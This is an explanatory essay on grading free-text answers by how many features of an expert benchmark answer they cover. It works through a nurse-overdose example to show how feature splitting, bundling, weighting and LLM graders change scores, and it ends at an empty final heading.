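# Scoring free-text answers by how many benchmark features they cover

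## How a response is scored against a list of features

Coverage scoring is a way of grading free-text answers. An expert writes a benchmark answer, which is the answer a good respondent should give, and divides it into features, the separate points that can earn credit. A grader, either a person or a language model, reads each response and decides which features it identifies. The score is the response's coverage, the share of features that the grader credits, usually on a scale from 0 to 100 or from 1 to 4. Examiners mark essays this way, and developers of AI benchmarks use the method to score language models on open questions in law, medicine, tax and ethics. The main difficulty is deciding whether a particular sentence in a response counts as a particular feature on the list.

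### Why exact match fails

A program can grade a multiple-choice question by comparing the chosen letter with the answer key. This doesn't work for free text, because there are many ways to word a correct answer. *Evaluating Open-Weight LLMs for Turkish Domain Documents Under Retrieval and Hardware Constraints* (2026) points out that even short answers with the same meaning can differ in number format, date format, inflection or phrasing.

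Exact-match scoring can reject many correct answers because they are worded differently from the key. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) put 142 questions about Australian clinical rules to a set of language models and scored the answers by exact match. Each model answered every question twice, once unaided and once with the governing rule supplied. In an early version, 168 of 3,042 model-question pairs were marked wrong both times. Manual inspection showed that models had often given the right answer in other words, such as "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb". Epstein then made nine of the free-text questions multiple choice and ran the models again, and the double failures on those nine fell from 107 to 16. Some of that fall may have occurred because recognising an answer is easier than producing one. Tidying up the text would not have solved the problem, since a program that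 ignored capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles resolved only 25 of the 107 double failures, and most of the others were paraphrases.

Those answers were a few words long. For an essay, nobody can write out all the acceptable versions in advance, and *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) makes this part of the definition of an open-text answer. Counting the words that a response shares with the benchmark answer does not help much, because this rewards copying and penalizes sound answers that use different words. On legal summaries, Nagl reports, experts' scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap.

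So a person or a model has to judge the response's meaning. One option is to give the whole response a single score, as *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) does with an integer from 0 to 100. A feature list still requires judgment but splits it into smaller questions, each about one point.

The idea is much older than language models. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the rubric, the written instructions that tell a grader what earns credit and how much, to educational measurement. Some graders of German law exams note what each part of the expected solution is worth, and this seems to make them agree more closely. In one mock exam that Nagl cites, the spread between graders was 5.25 grade points in a group without a point scheme and 2.94 in a group with one. Computer scientists developed a similar procedure for question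 answering. In 2003, assessors at TREC, the US standards agency's evaluation programme for search systems, listed the facts that a good answer should contain ("nuggets") and marked which ones appeared. According to Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, nuggets also became the basis for scoring summaries by their content units, as the Pyramid method does. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) recounts that assessors did the matching by hand and that the expense held the method back. Language models now do much of the matching.

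### The nurse case

Suppose a nurse gave a 40 kg patient 80 mg of a drug when the chart prescribed 1 mg per kg. The ward requires staff to report errors within an hour, but she gave the dose three hours ago and has told nobody. Respondents are asked which features of this situation bear on what she should do.

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) had language models, members of the public and professional philosophers name the morally relevant features of short scenarios. Other people then compared the responses in pairs, which shows which response was better but not how many of the relevant features either one covers. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, describe and re-examine MoReBench, a collection of moral dilemmas whose scoring method is closer to measuring coverage. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each dilemma, and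 a language model decides, yes or no, whether a response meets each one. Some of the criteria are not features in the strict sense, because they concern clear reasoning or the avoidance of harmful advice. The models' open-ended answers score roughly 60 to 75 per cent against these lists.

The nurse case needs only four features:

- F1: the patient received twice the prescribed dose.
- F2: staff must report errors within an hour.
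- F3: the deadline has passed.
- F4: the nurse has told nobody.

F2 and F4 repeat facts stated in the case. F1 and F3 each require a small inference. At 1 mg per kg, a 40 kg patient should get 40 mg, and 80 is twice 40. Three hours is longer than one. A respondent can therefore copy every number in the case without writing down F1 or F3.

Suppose that three responses come in.

- Response A: "The patient got double the dose on the chart. The ward wants to hear about errors inside an hour, that hour is over, and she still hasn't told anyone."
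- Response B: "A 40 kg patient got 80 mg where the chart says 1 mg per kg, and staff must report errors within an hour."
- Response C: "She doubled the dose and told nobody, so the staff now on duty do not know of the overdose. The patient may need an antidote. The chart was wrong."

### From features to a score

The procedure assumes that the benchmark answer is right, which can be false even in a field with written rules. One of Epstein's questions asked how long to continue preventive treatment for an Aboriginal teenager after an episode of acute rheumatic fever. The answer key followed a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed the rule in 2020. Of 28 models, 19 gave the current rule and lost the mark, while 8 gave the superseded rule and earned it. Epstein later corrected the key and rescored the answers. In an ethical case, there may be no guideline to check the benchmark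 answer against, so it may rest on the expert's judgment alone.

The expert then splits the benchmark answer into features by hand, as MoReBench's philosophers did when they wrote their criteria directly, or leaves the task to a model. In *Judge Like Human Examiners*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give a language model the question and the benchmark answer and have it produce a list of "scoring points". Each point gets a weight of 3 if it is critical, 2 if moderate and 1 if minor. The benchmark answer rarely settles the points and their weights by itself, so the person or model drawing up the list has to decide them. Nagl observes that a model solution to a law exam does not show which steps earn which points, or what an examiner can reasonably expect under exam conditions.

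The grader then reads a response against the list and gives a verdict on each feature. In MoReBench the verdict is yes or no. Yu and colleagues allow three values, 1 for a point that the response fully covers, 0.5 for one that it partly covers and 0 otherwise, and they ask the model to explain each verdict briefly. The grader looks for the meaning of a feature. Pradeep and colleagues note that a response can contain a nugget without sharing a single word with it, so matching takes inference. A rubric has to limit how much the grader may infer.

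Combining the verdicts is the easy part. If cᵢ is the credit for feature i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight, then for a list of n features

coverage = (c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

Multiplying by 100 turns the score into a percentage. Yu and colleagues use this formula, dividing by the total weight so that questions with long and short feature lists yield comparable scores. Nagl recommends adding up the points in code because language models make mistakes when they do it.

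Response A states all four features. With equal weights, its coverage is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 4 = 1, or 100. Any other weights would give the same score, because full credit on every feature makes the numerator equal the denominator. Weights can affect the score when a response earns less than full credit. A response that stated only F1 would score 25 with equal weights, but 3 ÷ 6, or 50, if the expert gave F1 a weight of 3 and left the others at 1.

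The formula's denominator depends only on the benchmark answer, so length doesn't directly raise a response's score, and a point that isn't on the list adds nothing, however good it is. Mistakes don't lower the score unless the rubric requires the grader to withhold credit for them or adds a separate penalty.

Many graders report a band in place of a percentage. The four-band scale used for the nurse case works as follows.

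| Band | Features that the response identifies | Number out of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | some, but under half | 1 |
| 3 | at least half, but not all | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | all | 4 |

Response A is in band 4. For a whole benchmark, the usual final step is to average the scores over all the questions.

### Why responses B and C are harder

Response B states F2 but only implies F1. It gives the patient's weight, the amount of the drug and the prescribed rate. Those three numbers are enough to work out that the dose was double the prescribed amount, but B never says that it was too high. The writer may have thought the overdose too obvious to spell out, or may have copied the numbers from the question without noticing it. The grader can't tell which from the text, so they need a rule for implied features, which a response does not state but which follow from what it says. A grader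 who is reluctant to choose between full credit and none may want to award half, but would need a reason to do so.

B does not earn F3, because it does not mention when the nurse gave the drug. The grader knows from the case that three hours have passed, but crediting B with F3 on that basis would score information that is missing from the response.

In Response C, "She doubled the dose" is F1 in different words and "told nobody" is F4, so both should be quick to score. The statement that the staff now on duty do not know of the overdose is harder. It is a consequence of F4, and arguably the reason F4 matters so much. Whether it counts as a separate point depends on how finely the expert divided the list, and this list has no separate feature for it.

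The antidote is an unlisted feature, meaning a point that C makes and the benchmark answer lacks. It may be the most urgent consideration for the patient, but it earns no credit under the formula. C also claims that the chart was wrong. Nothing in the case supports this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with C's opening, since the prescribed dose in F1 is the dose on the chart. The grader could ignore the claim, deduct something for it, or decide that it undermines the credit for F1. The formula doesn't cover this choice, so the rubric has to specify it.

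### Essay scoring in JFinBench

*JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) contains 321 questions from the latest editions of six Japanese finance and accounting exams. Most are multiple-choice or need only a short answer, but 23 are essay questions from the licensing exam for tax accountants. The score for an essay response is the fraction of the benchmark answer's key points that it covers.

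The grader is a language model, GPT-5.1. It receives the question, the benchmark answer, the response and a fixed set of instructions. Following the instructions, it first lists the key points of the benchmark answer. A key point may be a conclusion (such as an amount, or whether someone qualifies for a relief), the content of the rule behind it, or the application of that rule to the facts. The grader then decides whether the response covers each point in substance, and returns the number of points covered and the total number of points, both as whole numbers. Every point has the same weight, and the instructions do not provide for half credit.

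Under the instructions, the grader also accepts different wording, summaries and missing article numbers. A response with the wrong final amount loses the point. A false statement about something outside the benchmark answer does not lower the score, but one that contradicts a key point removes the credit for that point. Under these rules, the antidote in response C would not affect the score, and the remark about the chart would matter only if the grader took it to contradict F1. The instructions do not cover points that a reader could deduce from the response, so the grader would have to decide how to score response B without guidance.

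To check the grading, Sugiura and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 5.5, regrade the first run's answers with the same instructions. The two graders' scores correlated at 0.94, and no model's overall result changed by more than 1.7 points. This is reassuring for the benchmark as a whole but weaker evidence about the essays, which make up only 23 of the 128 answers per model that a language model grades. The rest are short answers and fill-in-the-blank forms, which leave graders much less room to disagree.

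The grader draws up a new list of key points each time it marks an essay, so two responses to the same question may be scored against different lists. If it finds eight key points in the benchmark answer the first time and ten the second, a response that covers six of them each time would score 75 and then 60.

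## What counts as one feature

The four features of the nurse case are only one way to divide the benchmark answer. Another expert might merge F2 and F3 into a single feature, "the one-hour deadline for reporting has passed". A third might split F1 into "the patient received the wrong dose" and "the dose was twice the correct dose". The scores change with each division, even though the three experts agree about the case and the responses are the same.

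The table gives the scores with equal weights, assuming the grader credits only what a response states and ignores C's remark about the chart.

| List | Features | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, F2, F3, F4 | 4 | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| F2 and F3 merged | 3 | 100 | 0 | 67 |
| F1 split in two | 5 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Both changes | 4 | 100 | 0 | 75 |

Response B loses its only credit when F2 and F3 merge, because it gives the rule without saying that the nurse has broken it. C doesn't mention the deadline, so the merger reduces its missing features from two to one. Splitting F1 helps C, since anyone who writes that she doubled the dose has also said that the dose was wrong. The first and last lists both have four features, but the gap between B and C grows from 25 points to 75.

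A more generous grader might credit B with F1, because F1 follows from B's numbers. B would then score 50, 33, 60 and 50 on the four lists, tying with C on the first and third and falling behind C on the other two. Response A scores 100 on all four lists because it states everything in the benchmark answer, however the expert divides it.

### Atomic and bundled features

Rubric writers are usually advised to make each feature atomic. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a benchmark of Saudi dialect and culture, defines an atomic criterion as one that tests exactly one thing, so that a response can't be both right and wrong under it. Its criteria must also not overlap, and together they must cover the whole correct answer.

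A bundled feature contains several points that could earn credit separately. An "all of" bundle earns credit only if the response includes every point, while an "any of" bundle earns full credit for one. The merged deadline feature is an "all of" bundle. If the expert had worded it as "mentions the deadline or the fact that she missed it", B would score 33 instead of 0. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), annotators had to split any criterion that joined conditions with "and", so that the grader could always give a clear pass or fail.

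Deciding when to stop splitting is harder. F2 could become three features: staff must report errors, there is a time limit, and the limit is one hour. *QAPyramid* (2024), a paper on scoring summaries, cites an earlier definition of an atomic unit as one that needs no further splitting to reduce ambiguity for human graders, and objects that this is still ambiguous. The definition does at least tie splitting to its purpose. An expert can reasonably stop when no likely response would state one part without the other. By that test, F1 is worth splitting only if some respondents will write that the dose was wrong without saying how, and the expert wants to give them partial credit.

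Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, use sample responses to decide what counts as one criterion. A language model drafts criteria after seeing eight responses to the question, splits any criterion that more than two of the responses satisfy, and discards criteria that overlap. On one benchmark the average list grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. This method suits their aim of picking the better of two responses, since a criterion that every response meets can't separate them. It would be a poor way to draw up a list for measuring coverage, because a point that every respondent makes is still part of the right answer, and a weaker set of respondents would produce a different list.

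### How much bundling changes scores

Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, measured the effect of splitting bundled criteria in HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Some of these criteria bundle several items, asking for "at least one of the following" or "all of the following". Dixit and Hosseini replaced each P-point bundle of N items with N separate criteria worth P/N points each. They left the rest of the rubric alone and had the same grader mark the same responses again.

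Splitting the "any of" bundles lowered scores, as expected, since a single point no longer earned full credit. In conversations with such a bundle, the average score fell by 8.4 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both wrote and graded the responses, and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded the same responses. Splitting the "all of" bundles raised scores by 18.9 points in the conversations that had them. A change in the grader's strictness would have moved scores in the same direction for both kinds of bundle, so the opposite changes suggest that the rubric's structure caused them.

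Most conversations contain no bundle, and the effect on whole benchmarks was much smaller. When one grader marked six models on HealthBench Professional, splitting every bundle lowered their scores by 0.6 to 2.9 points, depending on the model and the grader, and left their ranking unchanged. On a second medical benchmark, the scores barely changed. On a third, MentalHealthBench, they mostly rose, because more than half of its "any of" bundles are penalties, which deduct the full amount for a single fault. Bundling therefore seems to affect the meaning of a given score more than the ranking of models.

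Dixit and Hosseini recommend separate criteria, but they concede that whoever wrote a bundled criterion may have grouped the features deliberately. If any one of three drugs would treat the patient, a response that names one has answered the question, but it would get only a third of the credit if the criterion were split.

Language models can't yet reliably find bundled criteria. Five models flagged between 11.4 and 29.6 per cent of the same HealthBench Professional criteria as bundled. They agreed little about which criteria had any given kind of fault, with an average kappa of 0.08 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed much more when they graded responses against the criteria, with kappas of 0.74 to 0.88.

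Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found a similar weakness after damaging 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised only 18 per cent of the undamaged rubrics as sound. They also found that merging criteria improves one plausible measure of a rubric's quality, the average relevance of its criteria to the task. A merged criterion covers more of the task, so it looks more relevant, but it is harder to score fairly. Rewarding a model for writing relevant criteria may therefore teach it to merge them.

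### Features that depend on each other

F3 presupposes F2, because a deadline can't pass unless there is one, so the list counts one thing twice. In the nurse case, a respondent who writes "she has missed the one-hour deadline for reporting" earns half the marks with one clause. C loses half the marks for a single oversight, forgetting about the reporting rule.

Aich and colleagues distinguish this from redundancy. Two criteria are redundant if dropping one would change the points but not what the rubric evaluates, as with "clear writing" and "writing is easy to understand". A criterion that is a precondition of another can stay, such as "valid JSON" (a data format) beside "has the required keys". F2 and F3 are not redundant by this test, because B states the rule without its breach, and a list without F2 would give B no credit for stating the rule.

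The two halves of F1 are harder to decide. "Twice too high" entails "wrong dose", much as F3 presupposes F2, and a respondent could again state the weaker point alone. But Aich and colleagues also call a criterion redundant when another fully subsumes it, which suggests that "wrong dose" should go. Logic doesn't distinguish this pair from F2 and F3, so the expert has to judge whether the weaker point deserves credit on its own. A known reporting rule deserves that credit more than a vague description of an overdose does.

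An expert who wants to keep F2 and F3 as separate features can give them half a point each. The total weight is then 3, so B scores 0.5 ÷ 3, or 17%, and C scores 2 ÷ 3, or 67%. B still gets some credit for knowing the rule, and the deadline as a whole counts no more than the overdose.

Shen and colleagues automate a version of this by reducing the weight of criteria that responses tend to meet or miss together. They tested it by having GPT-4o, now an old model, pick the better of two responses. On 350 pairs, it was right 70.0 per cent of the time with equal weights, 72.4 per cent with weights chosen by a language model and 73.3 per cent with the correlation-based weights. The gap between the best and worst methods is only about a dozen pairs, but the three methods came out in the same order on a much larger set of human preferences. For scoring coverage, though, correlation is a loose guide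 to whether one feature depends on another. Respondents may state both F1 and F4 because they are attentive, which is no reason to give either feature less credit.

### Equal weights and expert weights

Splitting F1 into two equal features has the same effect on C as doubling the weight of F1, since (2 + 1) ÷ 5 is also 60%. Equal weights therefore give the most influence to whichever topic the expert happened to divide most finely. Dixit and Hosseini avoided this by sharing the original points among the new criteria.

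Experts can set the weights openly instead, as MoReBench's philosophers did, but their weights need checking too. Aich and colleagues compared the weights in expert-written rubrics for office work and command-line tasks with a panel's votes on which criteria were essential. The average correlation between the two orderings was only about 0.2 over the 48 rubrics that allowed a comparison. In 10 of these the correlation was negative, meaning that the less essential criteria tended to carry more points. However, the panel consisted of five expert roles played by GPT-5.5, so the result shows that the human experts' weights differ from a language model's votes on importance, but not which are right.

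Low weights limit how much hard-to-judge points can distort the score. In *Autorubric* (2026), two grading models agreed least often on the lowest-weighted criteria.

### Weights from several reference answers

*Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (Nenkova and Passonneau, 2004) proposed the Pyramid method for scoring summaries of news articles. Several people independently summarise the same articles. Annotators then look for content units, pieces of meaning no longer than a clause, that recur in different words. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. A few units appear in nearly every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape.

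The score is D ÷ Max. D is the total weight of the listed units in a response, and Max is the highest total that a response with the same number of units could reach. Units not in the pyramid have zero weight but still count towards the response's number of units.

Suppose four experts answer the nurse case independently. All four state F1, three state F2, three state F4 and two state F3, so the weights are 4, 3, 3 and 2, or 12 in total. If "told nobody" and the ignorance of the staff on duty count as one unit, Response C has four units: the doubled dose (4), the silence (3), the antidote (0) and the remark about the chart (0). So D is 7. The best four-unit answer would state all four features, so Max is 12 and C scores 7/12, or 0.58. If C had stopped after its first sentence, it would have had two units, Max would have been 4 + 3 = 7, and the score would have been 1.

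A score that rises when a response stops early measures selectivity more than coverage. In *The Pyramid Method*, Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown (2007) liken this score to precision and add a modified score that is closer to recall. Max is now the weight of the top units, counting as many as the reference answers contain on average. In the nurse case that average is 12 ÷ 4 = 3, and the top three units weigh 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. Response C scores 0.70 with or without its last two sentences, B scores 0.30 for stating F2, and A scores 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2. Nenkova and colleagues accept that scores above 1 are possible in theory but report that none occurred in practice. Coverage can't exceed 1 because it divides by the weight of the whole list. With these weights it would be 58 for C and 25 for B on the 100-point scale.

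The Pyramid method doesn't remove dependence between features. One of the 2004 examples has a unit of weight 4 for the accusation of two Libyans over the Lockerbie bombing and a unit of weight 3 for the date of their indictment. Nobody can give the date without mentioning the indictment. Nenkova and Passonneau noticed that when units are related, the one with the lower weight often depends on the one with the higher weight. They still treated all units as independent, which made annotators' agreement easier to analyse, and listed this among the method's drawbacks.

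Dropping the weights doesn't necessarily make the units count equally. *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation* (2024) describes a 2019 revision of the method that neither merges nor weights units, so the list can contain several with the same meaning. If a point from four summaries appears four times on the list, a response that makes it once can earn four credits, as if the point had a weight of 4.

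Weighting by frequency assumes that the writers are equally capable, as Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge. This is reasonable for a news summary, which should contain what most readers would consider important. The assumption is riskier in ethics or medicine, where one expert may notice something the others missed. If only one of the four experts had mentioned the antidote, it would have been listed with a weight of 1, a quarter of F1's.

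### Whose answer supplies the list

A benchmark with one expert answer per question has, in effect, a pyramid built from one reference. Nenkova and Passonneau studied how this affects scores, using ten 100-word summaries for each of three sets of articles. One summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8 depending on whose summary served as the single reference. In 8 per cent of the single-reference tests that compared two clearly different summaries, the worse one scored higher. Nenkova and Passonneau found that such reversals almost disappeared with four references, and they recommend four or five. Adding summaries also lengthened the lists, from between 34 and 40 units with four summaries to about 60 with ten. Nenkova and Passonneau conclude that no list is the correct one, and that a pyramid records only what people most often choose to include.

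Kilov and colleagues (2025) tested whether people would find philosophers' answers to moral questions better than answers from other sources. They wrote 12 new cases, based on everyday narratives, that contained irrelevant detail and avoided morally loaded wording. The answers came from eight sources, six of which were language models. For the other two, the researchers picked the best of three philosophers' answers to each case and the best of about five answers from the public.

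The 586 assessors, recruited online, worked without a fixed list of features. In each pair they chose the answer that better identified the morally salient ones. The researchers turned these choices into a strength β for each source, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which source i beats source j with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

The public's strength was set at 0. The philosophers did not differ significantly from the public in identifying features or in any other skill the assessors compared. Three models were significantly worse than the public at identifying features. The lowest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a strength of −0.35, which means its answer would beat the public's in about 41 per cent of comparisons.

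This is weak evidence that philosophers see no more than other people do. The assessors were themselves members of the public and may have missed what a philosopher would value. They also did not agree very closely. On average, 73 per cent of the assessors of a pair chose the more popular answer, and with eight or nine assessors per pair, random choices would give about 64 per cent. Still, anyone who takes a benchmark list from a single philosopher needs a better justification than that person's profession, such as a check that other experts would produce a similar list.

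The findings about models are out of date. They cover GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3, and newer models have long since overtaken all six.

### Same content, different count

Some of the same researchers later reached a more favourable view of newer models. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) introduced MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short moral cases. They asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list every morally relevant feature of each case. The models then repeated the task with irrelevant material added: an unrelated story with a negative, neutral or positive mood, incidental detail within the case, or an earlier conversation about something else. In one case, a family argues over who should care for its ageing relatives, and the added details include a ticking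 clock and creaking chairs.

In 34 of 40 comparisons (eight models with five kinds of addition each), the additions significantly changed the number of features a model listed. The content changed much less. The researchers compared the meaning of the lists with an embedding model, which turns text into vectors whose similarity a program can calculate. Lists for the same case with and without the additions had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86, depending on the model, while lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69. The models appear to have listed mostly the same considerations but divided them into features differently.

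These findings warrant some caution because lists for unrelated cases are an easy standard to beat, and the similarity measure may be too coarse to detect the loss of one important feature. A model that gave nearly the same generic list for every case would also look stable. The researchers tested only whether the counts changed, and did not report by how much or in which direction. The study also can't show that the features were the right ones, which is what the assessors in the 2025 study were trying to judge.

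Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the number of features a respondent lists as a measure of how much they noticed. Someone who writes "wrong dose" and "twice too high" on separate lines has listed two features but noticed one thing. Splitting a point this way doesn't raise a coverage score, because the grader counts features of the benchmark answer. The original Pyramid score is more vulnerable to this error because calculating Max requires counting the units in the response.

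Coverage can change with how the benchmark answer is divided into features. A language model that draws up a new list of features for each response, as in JFinBench, may well divide the same benchmark answer differently for reasons unrelated to the answer. An expert can prevent this by fixing the list and its weights before grading starts and using them for every response.

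## When a response has stated a feature

Once the list is fixed, the grader looks for each feature in the response. A response states a feature if it asserts the same thing, in any words. The grader can rely on ordinary knowledge of the language, for example that "doubled" means "made twice as large", but doesn't do calculations or supply missing facts for the respondent. Whether to credit a conclusion that the respondent leaves the reader to draw is a separate decision.

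New York's state education department, NYSED (2026), tells markers of its school science tests to accept accurate answers that differ from the printed examples and to overlook spelling mistakes that don't affect the science. Under the grading prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026), a paper on training language models with rubrics, a model should similarly give credit for the surface-area-to-volume ratio when a response says that smaller objects have proportionally more surface.

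### Sentences that come close

Many sentences resemble a feature without stating it. The table compares seven sentences with F1, "the patient received twice the prescribed dose", and shows how many of F1's five main words (patient, received, twice, prescribed, dose) each one contains.

| Sentence in a response | Relation to F1 | Shared words | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She gave double what the chart says." | states it in other words | 0 | yes |
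| "Check the prescribed dose twice before a patient has received it." | only shares its words | 5 | no |
| "The dose matters here." | names its topic | 1 | no |
| "A nurse gave a 40 kg patient 80 mg of a drug when the chart prescribed 1 mg per kg." | quotes the case back | 2 | no |
| "The patient never received twice the prescribed dose." | denies it | 5 | no |
| "You might think the patient received twice the prescribed dose, but 80 mg is right for this weight." | mentions it only to reject it | 5 | no |
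| "She doubled the dose, but that has no bearing on what she should do." | accepts the fact but not its relevance | 1 | no |

The last verdict is debatable, because the sentence does state the fact. But the question was which features bear on what the nurse should do, and the respondent wrongly treats the overdose as irrelevant. A grader who checks only for the fact would give credit, so the rubric should require the response to treat the feature as relevant.

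Quoting the case is a bigger problem for F2 and F4, because a respondent who pastes in the whole case has written down both and could score 50 without selecting anything. Nagl lists copying the case among the tricks that should not raise a score. Response B also repeats the reporting rule, but it picks the rule out as something that matters, as the question asked. A grader can hardly tell selection from copying in a case this short, where nearly every fact is relevant. The difference is easier to see in longer cases with irrelevant details.

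### The SemEval labels

Researchers tried to name the ways an answer can miss well before language models did the grading. Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew (2012), in *Towards Effective Tutorial Feedback for Explanation Questions*, wanted tutoring programs to react differently to a gap in a student's answer and to a mistake. They sorted answers under five labels, which Dzikovska, Nielsen and colleagues (2013), in *SemEval-2013 Task 7*, then used in an open competition between research teams:

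- Correct: the answer is a complete and correct paraphrase of the reference answer.
- Partially correct or incomplete: it contains some of the reference answer's information but not all.
- Contradictory: it explicitly contradicts the reference answer.
- Irrelevant: it is about the subject but doesn't give the necessary information.
- Not in the domain: it has no subject content, as with "I don't know".

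The data included about 3,000 answers to 56 questions on electricity and about 10,000 answers to 197 school science questions. One question, in the copy of the data on Hugging Face, asks students to describe the salt crystals that form when saltwater evaporates. The reference answer is that they are squares with Xs on top. "Organized cubes with X" is labelled correct, and "With Xs" is labelled partially correct. One student only restated the question, writing that saltwater evaporates over heat and turns into salt crystals, and that answer is labelled irrelevant.

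The labels don't work as well for a response with several features. For the school science answers, Dzikovska, Nielsen and Brew derived each label from earlier judgments about small parts of the reference answer, called facets. If a student contradicted one facet, they labelled the whole answer contradictory. Response C states F1 and F4, but a grader who took "The chart was wrong" to contradict F1 would have to label all of C contradictory, and C would lose credit for F4. Mixed answers like this were rare in the 2012 data, where most answers were a sentence or two long. They are more likely in essays, which is a reason to give a separate verdict on each feature.

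The 2013 competition included a pilot task of this kind, in which a program had to decide whether a student had expressed each facet or left it unaddressed. Only one team entered, and its best system scored between 0.77 and 0.82 on a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 is perfect.

The organisers also had programs process the question together with the student's answer, because students often leave out what the question already says, while reference answers repeat it. That is reasonable when the question only supplies background, but in the nurse case a blank response would score 100, because all four features follow from the case.

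### From word overlap to language models

Counting shared words, the simplest way to match a response with a feature, fails in the table above. The only sentence that deserves credit shares none of F1's main words, and three sentences that don't deserve credit share all five.

Dzikovska and colleagues measured the problem in 2012 by comparing two programs on the electricity answers. One learned from labelled examples to classify answers by their word overlap with the reference answer and with the question. It needed the overlap with the question because students often repeat the question. The other program parsed each answer and applied hand-written rules. Of the 656 answers that people had labelled contradictory, the overlap program marked 199 as correct. The rules marked only 23 as correct, but they couldn't interpret another 314. Hand-written rules rarely mistake a denial for a statement,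 but they miss many paraphrases. In this comparison they recognised 53 per cent of the correct answers, against 75 per cent for word overlap.

Most of the 2013 teams trained classifiers that combined several measures of similarity, often with grammatical analysis. When the task was only to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, just four of the nine systems did better on average than the word-overlap baseline. The classifiers also relied on graded answers to the same question. In the five-label task, the best score fell from 0.71 to 0.61 on new electricity questions and from 0.63 to 0.49 on new science questions. This is a serious limitation for a benchmark that has a different feature list for every question and few graded responses to train on.

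A language model doesn't need those examples. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), the model gets one criterion at a time and answers true or false with a brief explanation, or gives a rating from 0 to 10. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) also has models judge one rubric item at a time, on data that include the SemEval answers.

Models' grading errors still tend to raise scores. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, had 17 open-weight models assign the five SemEval labels. As the answers got harder to grade, the models labelled more of them partially correct, including contradictory and irrelevant ones. They also marked many of the hard partially correct answers as correct. These errors would all raise a coverage score, except where correct answers lost credit. The models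 had at most 14 billion parameters, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current graders. One of the models that held up better was 16.6 per cent accurate on the hardest fifth of the answers, partly because the researchers estimated an answer's difficulty from how many of these same models got it wrong.

One safeguard is to make the grader quote the passage that earns the credit. This helps a person check the verdict, but Nagl points out that a quotation doesn't show that the passage meets the criterion. A grader could quote "received twice the prescribed dose" from either sentence in the table that rejects F1.

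### Naming and explaining

Suppose a fourth respondent answers the nurse question with a list of labels: "Dosage, reporting rule, missed deadline, non-disclosure." The score depends on whether the rubric requires respondents to name each feature's topic, state the feature, or state it and explain why it matters.

| Rule for credit | A | B | C | List of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the topic | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
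| States the feature | 100 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| States it and explains why it matters | 0 | 0 | 25 or 50 | 0 |

If naming a feature is enough, B gets generous credit for mentioning the dose, the rule and a deadline. The list of labels loses half its marks if features must be stated, because "dosage" and "reporting rule" don't specify what was wrong with the dose or what the rule requires. Response A falls from 100 to 0 under the strictest scoring rule because it gives facts without reasons. C explains F4 by pointing out that the staff on duty don't know of the overdose, and a grader might also accept the antidote as the reason F1 matters.

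Crediting a bare mention is simple and repeatable. The grader only has to find the point, so two graders have less to disagree about. It also suits questions that ask which considerations matter without asking why. But it rewards vocabulary. Someone who knew only that the case involved a late report of a medication error could have written the list of labels without reading further. Vocabulary can also influence people who mark by hand, and Nagl cites evidence that grades in law rise with the amount of legal jargon. Nagl proposes crediting arguments.

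Requiring a response to state the feature removes much of the reward for vocabulary and keeps the grader's task fairly simple. I would not also require an explanation by default, because that changes what the score measures, as the fall in A's score shows.

A response can also explain a rule without naming it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that gave the substance of a legal provision, Section 1023/1, without its number. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, and three language models gave scores in between. The low score makes sense if the section number is essential, and the high ones if it is a detail. If a benchmark answer names a rule, the expert should decide in advance whether the name is part of the feature.

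### The LALA benchmark

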